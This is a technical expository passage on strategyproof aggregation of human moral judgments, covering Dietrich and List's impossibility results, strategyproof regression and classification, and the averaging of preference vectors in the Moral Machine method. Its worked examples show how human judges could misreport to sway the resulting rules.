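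If all judges are outcome-oriented, premise-based voting produces the same verdict as conclusion-based voting. A judge who thinks the act is wrong can do no better than answer yes to every premise, and one who thinks it isn't wrong can do no better than answer no. When everybody does this, each premise gets as many yes votes as there are judges who think the act is wrong. In the example, both premises fail by two votes to one, so the verdict is that the act isn't wrong. Dietrich and List prove that such an equilibrium exists for any number of premises, and also for rules under which any one of several conditions is enough to make the conclusion true.

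The panel then officially finds that nobody broke a promise and that there was an excuse, even though two of the three judges believe there was a promise and two believe there was no excuse. A designer who adopted premise-based voting to learn the panel's reasons would get votes that only restate the judges' verdicts.

Dietrich and List treat the mix of judges' motives as an empirical question. They suggest that judges have reason to care about premises when the findings set precedents. Someone answering a survey about a single dramatic case, such as who should get a kidney, is probably thinking more about the outcome than about precedents, though this is a guess.

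### Why protection against lying requires separate votes

The 2026 paper by Dietrich and List cited in the previous section extends these results to questions with many possible answers. In its main example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates of 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. Averaging is also inconsistent, since the average estimates of output per worker and number of workers imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

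A moral rule that multiplies the harm done by the agent's degree of responsibility would have the same problem. Adding scores instead of multiplying them solves the problem for the mean but not for the median. Suppose three judges score an act for cruelty and dishonesty. The first gives 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0 and 0. The median scores for cruelty and dishonesty are both 0, but the median of the judges' totals is 1.

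Theorem 1 uses six conditions:

- **Universality:** the aggregation rule accepts every combination of consistent reports.
- **Collective rationality:** the panel's answers are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which judge submitted which report.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** if the panel splits between two complete sets of answers, and one set wins with a certain group behind it, the other set would win with the same group behind it.
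- **Issuewise independence:** the panel's answer to each question depends only on the judges' answers to that question.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** the result stays the same when one more judge comes round to it.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule can meet all six conditions when three or more answers can be inconsistent together but consistent once any one is dropped, as with "it broke a promise", "nothing excuses it" and "it isn't wrong". With yes/no questions, treating judges and answers even-handedly points towards a majority vote on each question, but the example of the three judges shows that these votes can produce inconsistent answers.

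Theorem 2 shows that any non-manipulable rule satisfying universality must also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. These are the easiest of the six conditions to dispute. Independence, for example, seems odd because it ignores what people think about the promise when deciding whether the act is wrong. The argument for it is the one that applied to Judge 2. For monotonicity, suppose that five of ten judges report 10 and the other five report 20, so the mean is 15. If one of the judges reporting 10 actually believes 15, reporting 15 would raise the mean to 15.5, so that judge does better by reporting 10.

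Theorem 3 combines the other two. When answers can clash in this way, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. To protect against lying, the panel has to settle each question separately, but then it cannot take account of the links between questions, as it must to keep its answers consistent.

### What a designer could give up

A designer could give up universality. The median yields consistent answers if the judges differ only in strictness, meaning that of any two judges, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question. With an odd number of such judges, one of them is in the middle on every question, and the median matches all of that judge's answers. Judges 2 and 3 don't fit this pattern, because Judge 2 is stricter about the promise and Judge 3 about the excuse. Some political theorists hope that discussion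 leads people to see a problem along a single dimension, which would also remove the inconsistency. But a designer can't count on that, and discarding the reports that don't fit would exclude sincere judges.

Another option is to leave a question open unless an answer wins a supermajority. Let *z* be the size of the largest set of answers that can't all be held together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. Dietrich and List state that a panel of *n* judges is certain to be consistent exactly when the required number of votes is more than *n* − *n*/*z*. In the promise case, *z* is 3 if everybody accepts the connecting rule, so a panel of 100 needs 67 votes. Each accepted answer then has at most 33 opponents. If the panel accepted all three clashing answers, they would have at most 99 opponents between them, so at least one judge would hold all three, which no consistent judge does.

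Requiring 67 of 100 votes leaves exactly the hard cases undecided. If 67 judges see a broken promise and 67 see no excuse, as few as 34 may think the act is wrong, and then neither "wrong" nor "not wrong" reaches 67 votes. A system that has to act needs a default, and if the default is "not wrong", the contradiction returns, because the system also accepts that a promise was broken without excuse.

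Without pairwise neutrality, the panel can use a very cautious rule, under which it answers yes to a question only if every judge does. If everybody again accepts the connecting rule, all the judges say "wrong" exactly when they all say yes to both premises, so the panel is always consistent. No judge can manipulate the result either, because a judge who wants a yes can't override another judge's no. The impossibility theorem of 2007 excludes this rule only because the theorem allows judges to reject the connecting rule. The drawback is that any single judge, including a saboteur, can acquit anybody.

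*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that, under mild constraints, the only consistent rules that decide each of these questions separately are oligarchies, in which a yes requires the agreement of everyone in some fixed group. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) prove that even a rule that contradicts itself, if it does so rarely enough, must almost always give the same answers as an oligarchy or almost always give one fixed answer. Their theorem assumes that judges answer at random, like the coin-tossers above, so other rules might still work for panels whose members largely agree.

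A dictatorship violates the anonymity condition. Picking a judge by lot, as described earlier, avoids a permanent dictator, and the panel's answers are still consistent if it adopts all of that judge's. The theorems don't exclude this because they cover only rules that don't involve chance.

Judges could also give probabilities instead of yes/no answers. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, show that averaging then removes the contradiction. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the averages in the promise case are 2/3 for the broken promise, 2/3 for the lack of excuse and 1/3 for wrongness, which is a coherent set of probabilities. But judges still have an incentive to lie. Except in trivial cases, a non-manipulable rule that adopts any probabilities that all the judges agree on must be a dictatorship. The proof shows that these two conditions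 force the rule to be a weighted average, and a judge can shift a weighted average by exaggerating unless one person has all the weight.

The remaining possibility is to accept some manipulation. The 2026 paper suggests taking the median on each premise and deriving everything else, which keeps the answers consistent and the premises themselves non-manipulable. The result then depends on which questions the designer treats as premises. In the promise case, the designer could ask about any two of the three questions and infer the third:

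| Questions put to the vote | Panel's answers | Inferred answer | Whose view this matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise and excuse | Broken promise, no excuse | Wrong | Judge 1 |
| Promise and wrongness | Broken promise, not wrong | There was an excuse | Judge 2 |
| Excuse and wrongness | No excuse, not wrong | No promise broken | Judge 3 |

The designer who chooses the questions in effect chooses which judge's view decides the outcome. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, calls this agenda manipulation, and it doesn't require any judge to be dishonest. He also proves that premise-based voting is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent. Premise-based voting suits cases with an obvious order of reasoning, as when the judgment that an act was wrong rests on facts about promises and excuses. It is harder to defend when each moral judgment supports the others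 and none comes first.

Computational difficulty, which some researchers hope will prevent manipulation, is weak protection for a moral survey. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that manipulating premise-based voting is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly on every input. *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based* (2024) finds that most forms of manipulation stay hard even when the logical links are simple. But these hardness results concern the worst cases, and an outcome-oriented judge who wants an acquittal under the promise rule needs no calculation, because answering no to everything is always a best strategy.

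Giving up non-manipulability may also make fairer rules possible. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that protect the least satisfied judge or keep judges about equally satisfied, and proves that no strategyproof rule can do either. The paper mentions the moral choices of self-driving cars as an application.

Judges who cooperate can manipulate even a rule that settles each question separately. Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, find that independent and monotonic rules prevent manipulation by single judges and by pairs, if judges want to disagree with the panel on as few questions as possible. Three judges can be enough to manipulate these rules. Botan (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in JA*, gives an example in which five judges vote on three questions. Three of the judges each say yes to a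 different two of the questions, and the other two say no to everything. Every question fails by three votes to two, so each of the three disagrees with the panel twice. If all three say yes to everything, every question passes and each disagrees only once. The median on a single question doesn't allow this, because judges can't give up agreement on one question to gain it on others.

### Learning features or learning verdicts

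These theorems are about voting, so what they imply for learned moral rules is an inference. A designer could train one model to recognise broken promises and another to recognise excuses, then combine their outputs with a fixed formula, which is close to premise-based voting. Training a single model on final verdicts is closer to conclusion-based voting. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* merges several models' overall scores for a dilemma into one collective score, so it works at the level of verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduces data that would allow either approach. It covers 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and includes people's judgments of whether the action is acceptable, along with their rationales.

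Learning features separately should give consistent verdicts with reasons, but judges who care mainly about verdicts have a motive to distort the features. Distorting a feature in one case also affects others. To acquit one sympathetic person, a judge might deny an obvious broken promise, which teaches the system a narrower idea of what a promise is. The system may then acquit people this judge would condemn. This gives the judge a reason to be honest, though probably few people who fill in a survey think that far ahead.

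A designer could reduce the temptation by asking about features in a way that hides their effect on the verdict. For example, judges could read what two people said to each other and decide whether it amounted to a promise, without learning what happened afterwards. The designer could also check whether nearly everyone who thinks an act is wrong says yes to every premise, while nearly everyone else says no to every premise. This pattern may mean that judges are choosing their answers to fit their verdicts, but the answers may also be sincere, since people who dislike an act tend to think badly of everything about it.

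If the system learns verdicts directly, judges have no motive to lie about their reasons, but the system can't report which reasons they accepted. This protection works only if the designer takes a separate majority vote on each case. A model fitted to many verdicts uses the answers about one case to predict the answers about others. This links the cases, so a judge may be able to change the verdict on one by lying about another.

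## Fitting a rule to judges' labels without payments

To cover cases that no judge has seen, a designer picks a family of formulas, such as those of the form "wrongness = a + b × harm", and chooses the one that best fits the judges' reports.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, set out a general model of how judges could manipulate that choice. Judge *i* has an opinion oᵢ(x) about the right grade for every case *x*, and a distribution ρᵢ describes how much each case matters to that judge. The designer asks each judge to grade some cases and fits a formula *f* to all the grades, which machine-learning researchers call labels. The cases are public, so judges can lie only about the grades. Judge *i* wants to keep the expected error small:

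Rᵢ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), oᵢ(x))], with *x* drawn from ρᵢ

Here ℓ measures how far the formula's grade is from the judge's. The designer wants the average error over all judges to be small.

The usual method chooses the formula with the smallest total error on the reported grades. Least squares, the most common version, adds up the squared errors, while another version adds up the absolute errors. If each formula in the family gives every case the same grade, least squares gives the mean of the reports and absolute error gives the median. The median's resistance to lying carries over to more complicated formulas, but only under a strong assumption about what judges care about.

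### When each judge cares about one case

Dekel and colleagues prove that fitting by absolute error is group-strategyproof if each judge grades one case and cares only about the grade the formula gives that case. The family of formulas must be convex, meaning that any blend of two formulas in the family is also in it. The designer also needs a fixed way to choose between formulas that fit equally well.

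To see why it works, suppose a coalition's lies change the chosen formula from *f* to *g* and leave no member of the coalition worse off.

1. Replace each liar's report with the grade that *g* gives to that liar's case. The designer would still choose *g*, because this reduces *g*'s error by the full distance the report moved, and no other formula's error by more.
2. Now blend a little of *g* into *f*. If *f* and *g* agree on a liar's case, nothing changes there. Otherwise, since the liar is no worse off under *g*, the liar's true grade and the substituted report are on the same side of *f*'s grade. The small step therefore changes the absolute error by the same amount whether the designer measures it from the truth or from the lie.
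3. Since *f* fits best when the coalition is honest, the step can't reduce the total error on the honest grades. It therefore can't reduce the total error on the false ones either.
4. Along the path from *f* to *g*, the total absolute error is bowl-shaped, so if it doesn't fall at the start, it never falls. So *g* fits the false reports no better than *f* does. The two formulas tie, and the fixed tie-break picks the same one both times, which means that the lies changed nothing.

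Any lie that does change the formula must therefore leave at least one of the liars worse off.

Under least squares, a report has more influence the further it is from the formula, so a judge can gain by exaggerating, as under the mean. Dekel and colleagues prove that the same happens with any strictly convex error measure that grows faster than any linear function. Unless the family of formulas can fit every possible set of grades perfectly, some set of true grades gives a judge a reason to lie.

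Error measures that grow more slowly than distance have the opposite fault, because they can reward a judge for pretending to be moderate. Suppose four judges' honest grades are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the designer minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors. The result is 2. If the judge at 6 reports 4 instead, the result becomes 4, which is closer to that judge's honest grade.

### A small example

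Suppose five judges each grade a different act for wrongness from 0 to 100. The acts differ in how much harm they do, and the designer fits a straight line relating grade to harm.

| Harm | Honest grade | Least-squares line | Absolute-error line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 52 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Sum of absolute errors | | 32 | 30 |
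| Sum of squared errors | | 280 | 300 |

The judge who graded the act with harm 1 thinks it deserves 40, but least squares gives it 32. Each extra point in this judge's report raises the act's grade by 0.3, so a report of 66.7 brings it to 40. The absolute-error line gives the act 30, and the judge can't raise that grade because any report above 30 leaves the line unchanged and a report below 30 can only lower the grade.

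In some business settings, it is reasonable to assume that each judge cares about a single case. The fashion chain Zara forecasts demand partly from requests by store managers, whose pay depends on sales in their own shops. Dekel and colleagues quote researchers who believe that managers often ask for more than they need. A hospital reporting how urgently its own patient needs a kidney would be in a similar position.

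The assumption is much less plausible for moral judges, who usually want to change the standard for every act. Suppose the judge who graded the most harmful act at 90 agrees with the line about the harmless act, but would give 40, 60 and 80 to the acts with harm 1, 2 and 3. The line fitted to honest labels by absolute error misses these three views by 10 points each, a total of 30. If the judge reports 100 instead of 90, the line becomes steeper and gives the four harmful acts 32.5, 55, 77.5 and 100. It then misses the judge's views by 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 10 points, a total of 25. The judge has accepted a 10-point miss on the graded act to reduce the misses on the other three by 15 points in total, which the proof doesn't rule out.

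### The price in accuracy

A designer also needs to know how much accuracy a method loses by keeping judges honest. Researchers measure this loss with an approximation ratio, which is the method's error divided by the smallest possible error on the judges' true grades, in the worst case. A ratio of 1 means that no accuracy is lost. For squared error, the five judges' absolute-error line has a ratio of 300/280, or about 1.07, but other sets of grades give much higher ratios.

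Suppose the designer fits "wrongness = *b* × harm". Ten judges each grade an act with harm 1 and report 0, and one judge grades an act with harm 9 and reports 90. Minimizing absolute error sets *b* to 0, because raising it would add more error on the ten minor acts than it would remove on the serious one. The total squared error is then 8,100, about 9 times the 890 or so that least squares gives. Larger panels can produce higher ratios.

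Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, remove this dependence on the size of the panel by weighting the absolute errors. The weights come from leverage scores. A judge's leverage τᵢ is the amount by which the least-squares grade for the judge's case moves when the judge's report rises by one point. In the five-judge example, the scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. They always add up to *d*, the number of coefficients, which is 2 for a line with an intercept. Huang and colleagues choose the formula that minimises

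Σ √τᵢ · |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

where yᵢ is judge *i*'s report on case xᵢ. Judges can't influence the weights, because leverage depends only on the cases. The method is therefore still group-strategyproof, by a theorem of Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*. Their theorem allows any weights fixed in advance, as well as a convex penalty on the coefficients, which machine-learning engineers often add to stop a model from fitting noise.

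With eleven judges, weighting by leverage makes the serious act count nine times as much as each minor one. The formula becomes "wrongness = 10 × harm", with a squared error of 1,000 and a ratio of about 1.12. In the five-judge example, the weights do not change the line.

Huang and colleagues prove that the ratio for squared error is never more than *d* + 1. Let r* be the list of errors that honest least squares leaves, and r̂ the list that the weighted method leaves. Part of r̂ is error that no choice of coefficients could remove. It is the same for every formula in the family, so its length is at most that of r*. Call the remaining part Pr̂. Its length satisfies

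‖Pr̂‖ ≤ Σ √τᵢ|r̂ᵢ| ≤ Σ √τᵢ|rᵢ*| ≤ √d · ‖r*‖

The first inequality holds because an error of one point on case *i* adds at most √τᵢ to the length of Pr̂. The next holds because the chosen formula has the smallest weighted sum. The last follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the leverage scores add up to *d*. The two parts of r̂ are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to ‖r̂‖², which is at most (d + 1)‖r*‖².

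No other strategyproof method that avoids randomness has a better worst case. Before this result, the best known guarantee was a ratio equal to the number of judges, and Chen and colleagues had shown only that no such method could guarantee a ratio below 2. A formula with 23 coefficients, as many as in the Moral Machine model, can therefore have up to 24 times the smallest possible squared error. The proof that this limit is tight uses specially constructed sets of cases with only one more judge than coefficients, so the error will probably be much lower in ordinary surveys.

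Weighting by leverage also gives a lot of influence to whoever grades an unusual case. In the example, the judge who grades the serious act now sets the formula, whatever the other ten report. A designer can prevent this by giving each extreme case to several judges, which lowers each judge's leverage.

Quantile rules are strategyproof on a single scale, but this property doesn't carry over to formulas. The equivalent method for fitting a line weights errors above and below it differently, and Chen and colleagues give an example in which a judge gains by lying when the designer aims for the 40th percentile. So a designer who wants a rule that is slow to condemn can't just fit a low percentile and assume judges will be honest.

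### What a lottery can improve

If judges care about their expected absolute error, randomization reduces the accuracy lost in keeping them honest. In the simplest case, one grade applies to everything. Huang and colleagues use the mean of the reports half of the time and a randomly chosen judge's report the other half. Suppose one of *n* judges exaggerates by 10 points. With probability 1/2, the designer uses the mean, which moves by 10/*n* points, so the judge gains at most that much. With probability 1/(2*n*), the designer uses this judge's report, and the result is 10 points from the judge's true opinion. The expected loss is therefore 5/*n* points, which is at least as large as the expected gain.

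For longer formulas, the method draws about half as many judges as there are coefficients, favouring groups whose cases differ from one another. It then uses least squares to choose among the formulas that fit those judges' reports exactly. For d coefficients, the ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 1.5 for one or two coefficients and about 1.92 for 23. Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery can guarantee a lower ratio.

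This improvement depends on how much more judges mind large errors than small ones. If their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, so that a 20-point miss is four times as bad as a 10-point one, no lottery can beat *d* + 1. For every other power of the error, some lottery does better than *d* + 1. A designer rarely knows which power describes a judge's moral concern, and a lottery designed for the wrong one may reward lying. The weighted absolute-error method is safer in this respect because it needs only single-peaked preferences.

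### If the designer uses least squares anyway

Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, study least squares and similar methods when some or all of the judges report strategically. Reports have to stay within a fixed range, and each judge still cares about one case. They prove that there is always an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no strategic judge can gain by changing their own. There may be several equilibria, but they all produce the same formula.

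In equilibrium, every strategic judge either gets exactly the grade they want or reports an end of the scale. If all five judges in the earlier example act strategically, their reports become 0, 100, 0, 100 and 83.3. The least-squares line then gives the five acts 23.3, 40, 56.7, 73.3 and 90. Its squared error against the honest grades is 500, compared with 300 for the absolute-error line. The judges at harm 1 and harm 4 get exactly the grades they want, so all of the error falls on the other three.

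Hossain and Shah also prove that some strategyproof method would produce the equilibrium formula directly from honest reports. This extends Louis and colleagues' result for the mean, where full strategic play gives the same result as a median with evenly spaced fixed votes. A strategyproof method can therefore be very inaccurate, because the equilibrium can be. When one grade applies to every case, the equilibrium error can exceed the honest least-squares error by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of judges, even if only one of them is strategic. When the formula is a line, this factor has no upper limit. In their example, two judges with nearly identical cases pull in opposite directions and tilt the line. If the gap between the two cases is a tenth of the range, the error is at least 101 times as large as with honest least squares.

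These equilibria assume that judges know enough about one another's reports to find their best replies. Most people who fill in a moral survey don't, so the equilibria are better read as a warning about informed and persistent judges than as a forecast of how most judges will report.

A laboratory experiment suggests that people do exploit least squares. In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015) asked participants to report a private value to an authority, which used the reports to estimate everyone's true value. Each participant wanted their own estimate to be close to their true value. The experiment compared least squares with a resistant line, which splits the cases into those with low and high values and makes the median error zero in both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is group-strategyproof. Participants misreported more under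 least squares. In the working paper of the same title, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) also report that only the resistant line gave unbiased estimates and that participants earned significantly less under least squares.

The result agrees with the experiments on the mean and the median described earlier. We can't infer much about moral judges from it, though, because each participant cared about only one number and had no opinion about where the rest of the line should go.

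### Judges who care about many cases

When judges care about several cases, absolute error no longer prevents lying, even if they grade all the cases they care about. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two judges each label three acts, using 1 for wrong and 0 for permissible, and the designer must give all six acts the same grade. The first judge's labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The labels are evenly split and the tie-break sets the grade to 0, so the first judge disagrees with the grade on two of their three acts. If this judge instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the grade becomes 1, and the judge disagrees with it on only one act.

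Dekel and colleagues remove the incentive to lie with a method they call project-and-fit. It first finds the single grade that best fits each judge's own labels and replaces all of that judge's labels with it. It then fits the formula to the new labels by minimizing absolute error. The method itself changes the first judge's labels to 1, 1 and 1, so that judge has no need to lie. The method is group-strategyproof when the formula is a constant or has the form "wrongness = b × harm".

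Its approximation ratio is 3, this time for absolute error. At least half of the replaced labels lie at or above the final grade, and at least half lie at or below it. When a judge's replaced label is on one side of the final grade, so are at least half of that judge's real labels, so each side has at least a quarter of all the real labels. If the best grade is higher than the final grade, moving up to it would increase the error on at least a quarter of the labels and reduce it on at most three quarters, which limits the ratio to 3.

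No strategyproof method without payments or chance can do better, even with two judges. Suppose one judge gives every act a high grade and the other gives every act a low one. An accurate method can be made to produce a result close to one of the two grades, say the high one. Now suppose the first judge sincerely changes just under half of their labels to the low grade. The result has to stay where it was, because this judge still prefers the high grade and could otherwise get it by reporting their old labels. But nearly three quarters of all the labels are now low, so the error is almost three times the minimum.

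Dekel and colleagues offer no good method for formulas with more than one coefficient, which include most moral formulas. Project-and-fit fails even for a line with an intercept. They conjecture that once a formula has two or more coefficients and each judge labels at least three cases, any strategyproof method that can produce every formula in the family must be a dictatorship. A fixed dictator doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio can then be arbitrarily large. In their example with two judges, one formula fits both almost perfectly, but the formula either judge prefers gets the other's labels completely wrong. A later section discusses payments, which can restore honesty for any error measure.

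In practice, a judge labels only a sample of the cases they care about. This weakens the guarantees slightly, since an unrepresentative sample can make a small lie worthwhile. Dekel and colleagues show that the possible gain from lying shrinks as the sample grows. Halving that gain takes about four times as many cases per judge.

### Yes/no labels

Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, study the same problem with yes/no answers from judges, counting mistakes instead of distances. They start with a designer choosing between two rules, such as a strict one and a lenient one. Their deterministic method credits all of a judge's labels to whichever rule fits most of them, much as project-and-fit does, then picks the rule with the larger total. It is group-strategyproof, with a ratio of 3. In the worst case, the judges who support the winning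 rule gave barely half of the labels, and each agrees with it on barely half of their own cases, so the rule matches only about a quarter of all labels.

Choosing the rule at random lowers the worst-case ratio from 3 to 2 if the designer uses the right probabilities. Meir and colleagues choose each rule with probability proportional to the square of its total support. If the strict rule has 60% of the support, it wins with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Choosing it with probability 60% would also be strategyproof, but the worst-case ratio could then come close to 3. The best possible worst-case ratios are 3 without randomization and 2 with it.

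Most families contain far more than two rules. For these, Meir and colleagues assume that all judges label the same cases and give them the same importance, which fits a survey with a shared questionnaire. For some families, every deterministic strategyproof method has a ratio that grows in proportion to the number of judges. The best general guarantee they give for such methods with *n* equally weighted judges is 2*n* − 1, or 199 for a panel of 100, and it comes from making one judge a dictator.

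The designer does much better by picking one judge at random as the dictator and adopting the rule that best fits that judge's labels. If the *n* judges have equal weight, the expected number of mistakes is at most 3 − 2/*n* times the minimum, for any family of rules.

A short argument gives this figure. Let *c* be the best rule for the whole panel, and let dᵢ be the number of labels on which it disagrees with judge *i*. If the designer draws judge *i*, the chosen rule disagrees with that judge at most dᵢ times, because it fits the judge at least as well as *c* does. Since judge *i* disagrees with *c* dᵢ times, and *c* disagrees with any judge *j* dⱼ times, the chosen rule disagrees with judge *j* at most 2dᵢ + dⱼ times. Averaged over all pairs of judges, this bound is three times the minimum, or slightly less once we count the pairs in which *i* and *j* are the same person. For some families,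 no strategyproof method can do better, even if it uses randomness.

If every judge's labels already match some rule in the family, the ratio falls to 2 − 2/*n*. Meir and colleagues apply this to panels that vote on logically linked questions, where the rules are the consistent sets of answers. In the example of the broken promise, adopting any one judge's answers produces four disagreements with the other two judges. The only other consistent set (there was no broken promise, there was an excuse, and the act wasn't wrong) produces five. Drawing a judge by lot therefore produces as few disagreements as possible in that case. But the guarantee requires judges to give the questions the same relative importance, so it doesn't apply if some care only about the verdict and others care about the reasons.

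A ratio of 3 is useful only when judges largely agree. If the best rule contradicts 3% of the labels, a randomly chosen judge's rule contradicts at most about 9% on average. If the best rule contradicts 30%, the guarantee allows 90%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each case. Meir and colleagues say that such ratios aren't very useful once the best possible error is above 5% or 10%. Moral surveys concentrate on contested cases, so many will have a best possible error above that level.

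A designer who has a good guess at the best rule, perhaps from an earlier survey, can sometimes do better. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) modifies project-and-fit by adding copies of the guess to the judges' labels, like the fixed votes in Moulin's theorem. With 60 copies for every 100 labels, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 if the guess is right and rises to 9 if it is badly wrong. The method works for constants and for formulas like "wrongness = b × harm". For yes/no labels and three or more possible rules, a guess generally doesn't help. Any lottery that improves on random dictatorship when the guess is right has a ratio that grows with the number of judges when the guess is wrong.

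Random dictatorship can also give judges a reason to label individual cases falsely. Suppose a judge's views are too subtle for any rule in the family to capture, and the survey includes unusually many exceptions to the rule the judge thinks is best overall. If the designer draws this judge, honest labels may lead to a rule the judge dislikes. The judge does better by labeling every case as the preferred rule would. Meir and colleagues prove that this helps the designer, because the number of cases the survey needs no longer grows with the number of judges. But the labels then show only which rule the judge prefers, so the designer can't use them to learn what the judge thinks about the exceptions.

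## Averaging moral preference vectors in the Moral Machine method

The Moral Machine method averages the judges' separate lists of weights instead of fitting one formula to everybody's labels. Feffer and colleagues worked out how judges could exploit that average, and their strategic analysis is probably the most detailed one for any published method of learning a moral rule.

### Moral priorities as directions

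Suppose outcomes differ only in how many people the car spares and how far those people were obeying the law. A judge who gives these features weights of 3 and 1 has the vector (3, 1), which we can draw as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction affects which outcome the judge chooses. A second judge with the vector (6, 2) has an arrow pointing the same way and gives every outcome twice the first judge's score, so the two always choose the same outcome.

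The angle between two arrows shows how often two judges agree. To compare two outcomes, subtract the features of one from the features of the other. The difference is also an arrow, and a judge prefers the first outcome if this arrow points less than 90 degrees away from the judge's own. Each judge therefore divides all possible differences into two halves. If the judges' arrows are φ degrees apart, the halves match except in two wedges, each φ degrees wide. When differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the judges agree on a share of cases equal to

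(180 − φ)/180

The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 53 degrees apart, so judges with these vectors agree on about 70% of cases. Judges whose vectors are at right angles agree on half, and judges with opposite vectors never agree.

### What an honest minority gets

Feffer and colleagues study a population with a majority and a minority, where the minority makes up a share α of the judges. Everyone in a group has the same true vector. Judges report vectors directly instead of clicking through dilemmas, and every report has length 1, so nobody gains influence by reporting larger weights. Differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. Each group acts as one player and wants the rule to agree with it as often as possible, so it wants the average's direction to be as close as possible to that of its own true vector.

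Suppose both groups are honest, the minority has 30% of the judges, and the two vectors are at right angles. The average then combines 0.7 units in the majority's direction with 0.3 in the minority's, so it points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's vector. The averaged rule disagrees with the majority on 23.2/180 of all cases, while the groups disagree with each other on 90/180. The minority therefore wins about 26% (23.2/90) of the disputed cases.

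For any angle φ between the groups, the average lies ψ degrees from the majority's vector, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins ψ/φ of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, ψ is 18.8 and the minority's share falls to about 12.5%. Most of the minority's vector now points against the majority's, so it shortens the average more than it turns it. Shortening has no effect on the verdicts. If the groups are directly opposed, the minority only shortens the average and wins nothing.

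### How far a minority can pull the average

A minority that knows the majority's report can do better by lying. Draw the majority's contribution as a line of length 1 − α and add the minority's, of length α, to the end of it. The average is the third side of the triangle. By the law of sines,

sin(angle from the average to the majority's report) = α/(1 − α) × sin(angle from the average to the minority's report)

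The last sine can't be more than 1, so the minority can turn the average by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)). This limit is about 3 degrees for a 5% minority, 25 degrees for a 30% minority and 55 degrees for a 45% minority.

To move the average the full 25 degrees, the minority has to report a vector about 115 degrees from the majority's, which is at right angles to the resulting average. A minority whose true vector is 90 degrees from the majority's does this by exaggerating its disagreement, which raises its share of disputed cases from 26% to 28%. But a minority at 150 degrees has to understate its disagreement, which raises its share from 12.5% to 17%.

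Minorities that hardly disagree with the majority gain the most. If the true vectors are less than 25 degrees apart, a 30% minority can move the average to its own vector and win every dispute, as long as the majority stays honest.

### Why the majority can cancel the pull

The majority can always undo this. Suppose the minority reports a vector D, and the majority wants the average to point in its own true direction, A*. It needs a report A of length 1 such that

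0.7A = L·A* − 0.3D

for some positive length L. Start at the point −0.3D, which is 0.3 units from the origin, and walk in the direction A*. The starting point is inside a circle of radius 0.7 around the origin, so the walk must cross the circle, and the crossing point is 0.7A. The minority can't rely on the same trick, because it would start 0.7 units from the origin, outside its own circle of radius 0.3, and might walk straight past it.

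Feffer and colleagues look for pure equilibria, in which each group makes one fixed report instead of randomising. In any such equilibrium the average must equal the majority's true vector, because otherwise the majority would change its report. The minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority tilts its own report 25 degrees the other way to compensate. No other report would pull the average further towards the minority's view, and the minority loses every case on which the groups disagree.

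This arrangement fails if the groups are nearly opposed. Suppose they are 160 degrees apart and the majority tilts its report 25 degrees away from the minority. The minority's true vector is then 185 degrees from that report in one direction and 175 in the other, so the minority does better by pulling the average round the shorter way. The majority then tilts back, the minority switches again, and the reports never settle. Feffer and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups is less than 180 − arcsin(α/(1 − α)) degrees. The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 125 for a 45% minority.

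Share of disputed cases that a 30% minority wins:

| Angle between the groups | Both honest | Minority lies, majority honest | Both strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20° | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 90° | 26% | 28% | 0% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 17% | 0% |
| 160° | 9% | 16% | No pure equilibrium |

On a scale with two ends, a minority can keep some influence even when every judge reports strategically. If 60 judges want 0 and 40 want 1, the majority can't report anything below 0, so the mean stays at 0.4. Directions have no ends, so the majority can always adjust its reports to offset the minority's.

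### Whether the groups have to coordinate

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group of hundreds or millions of judges can be treated as one player even if its members don't collude, provided each judge knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. If independent judges produced a different average from coordinated groups, at least one group would miss its best result. Since its members all want the same thing, at least one of them would also be missing their best result and would change their report.

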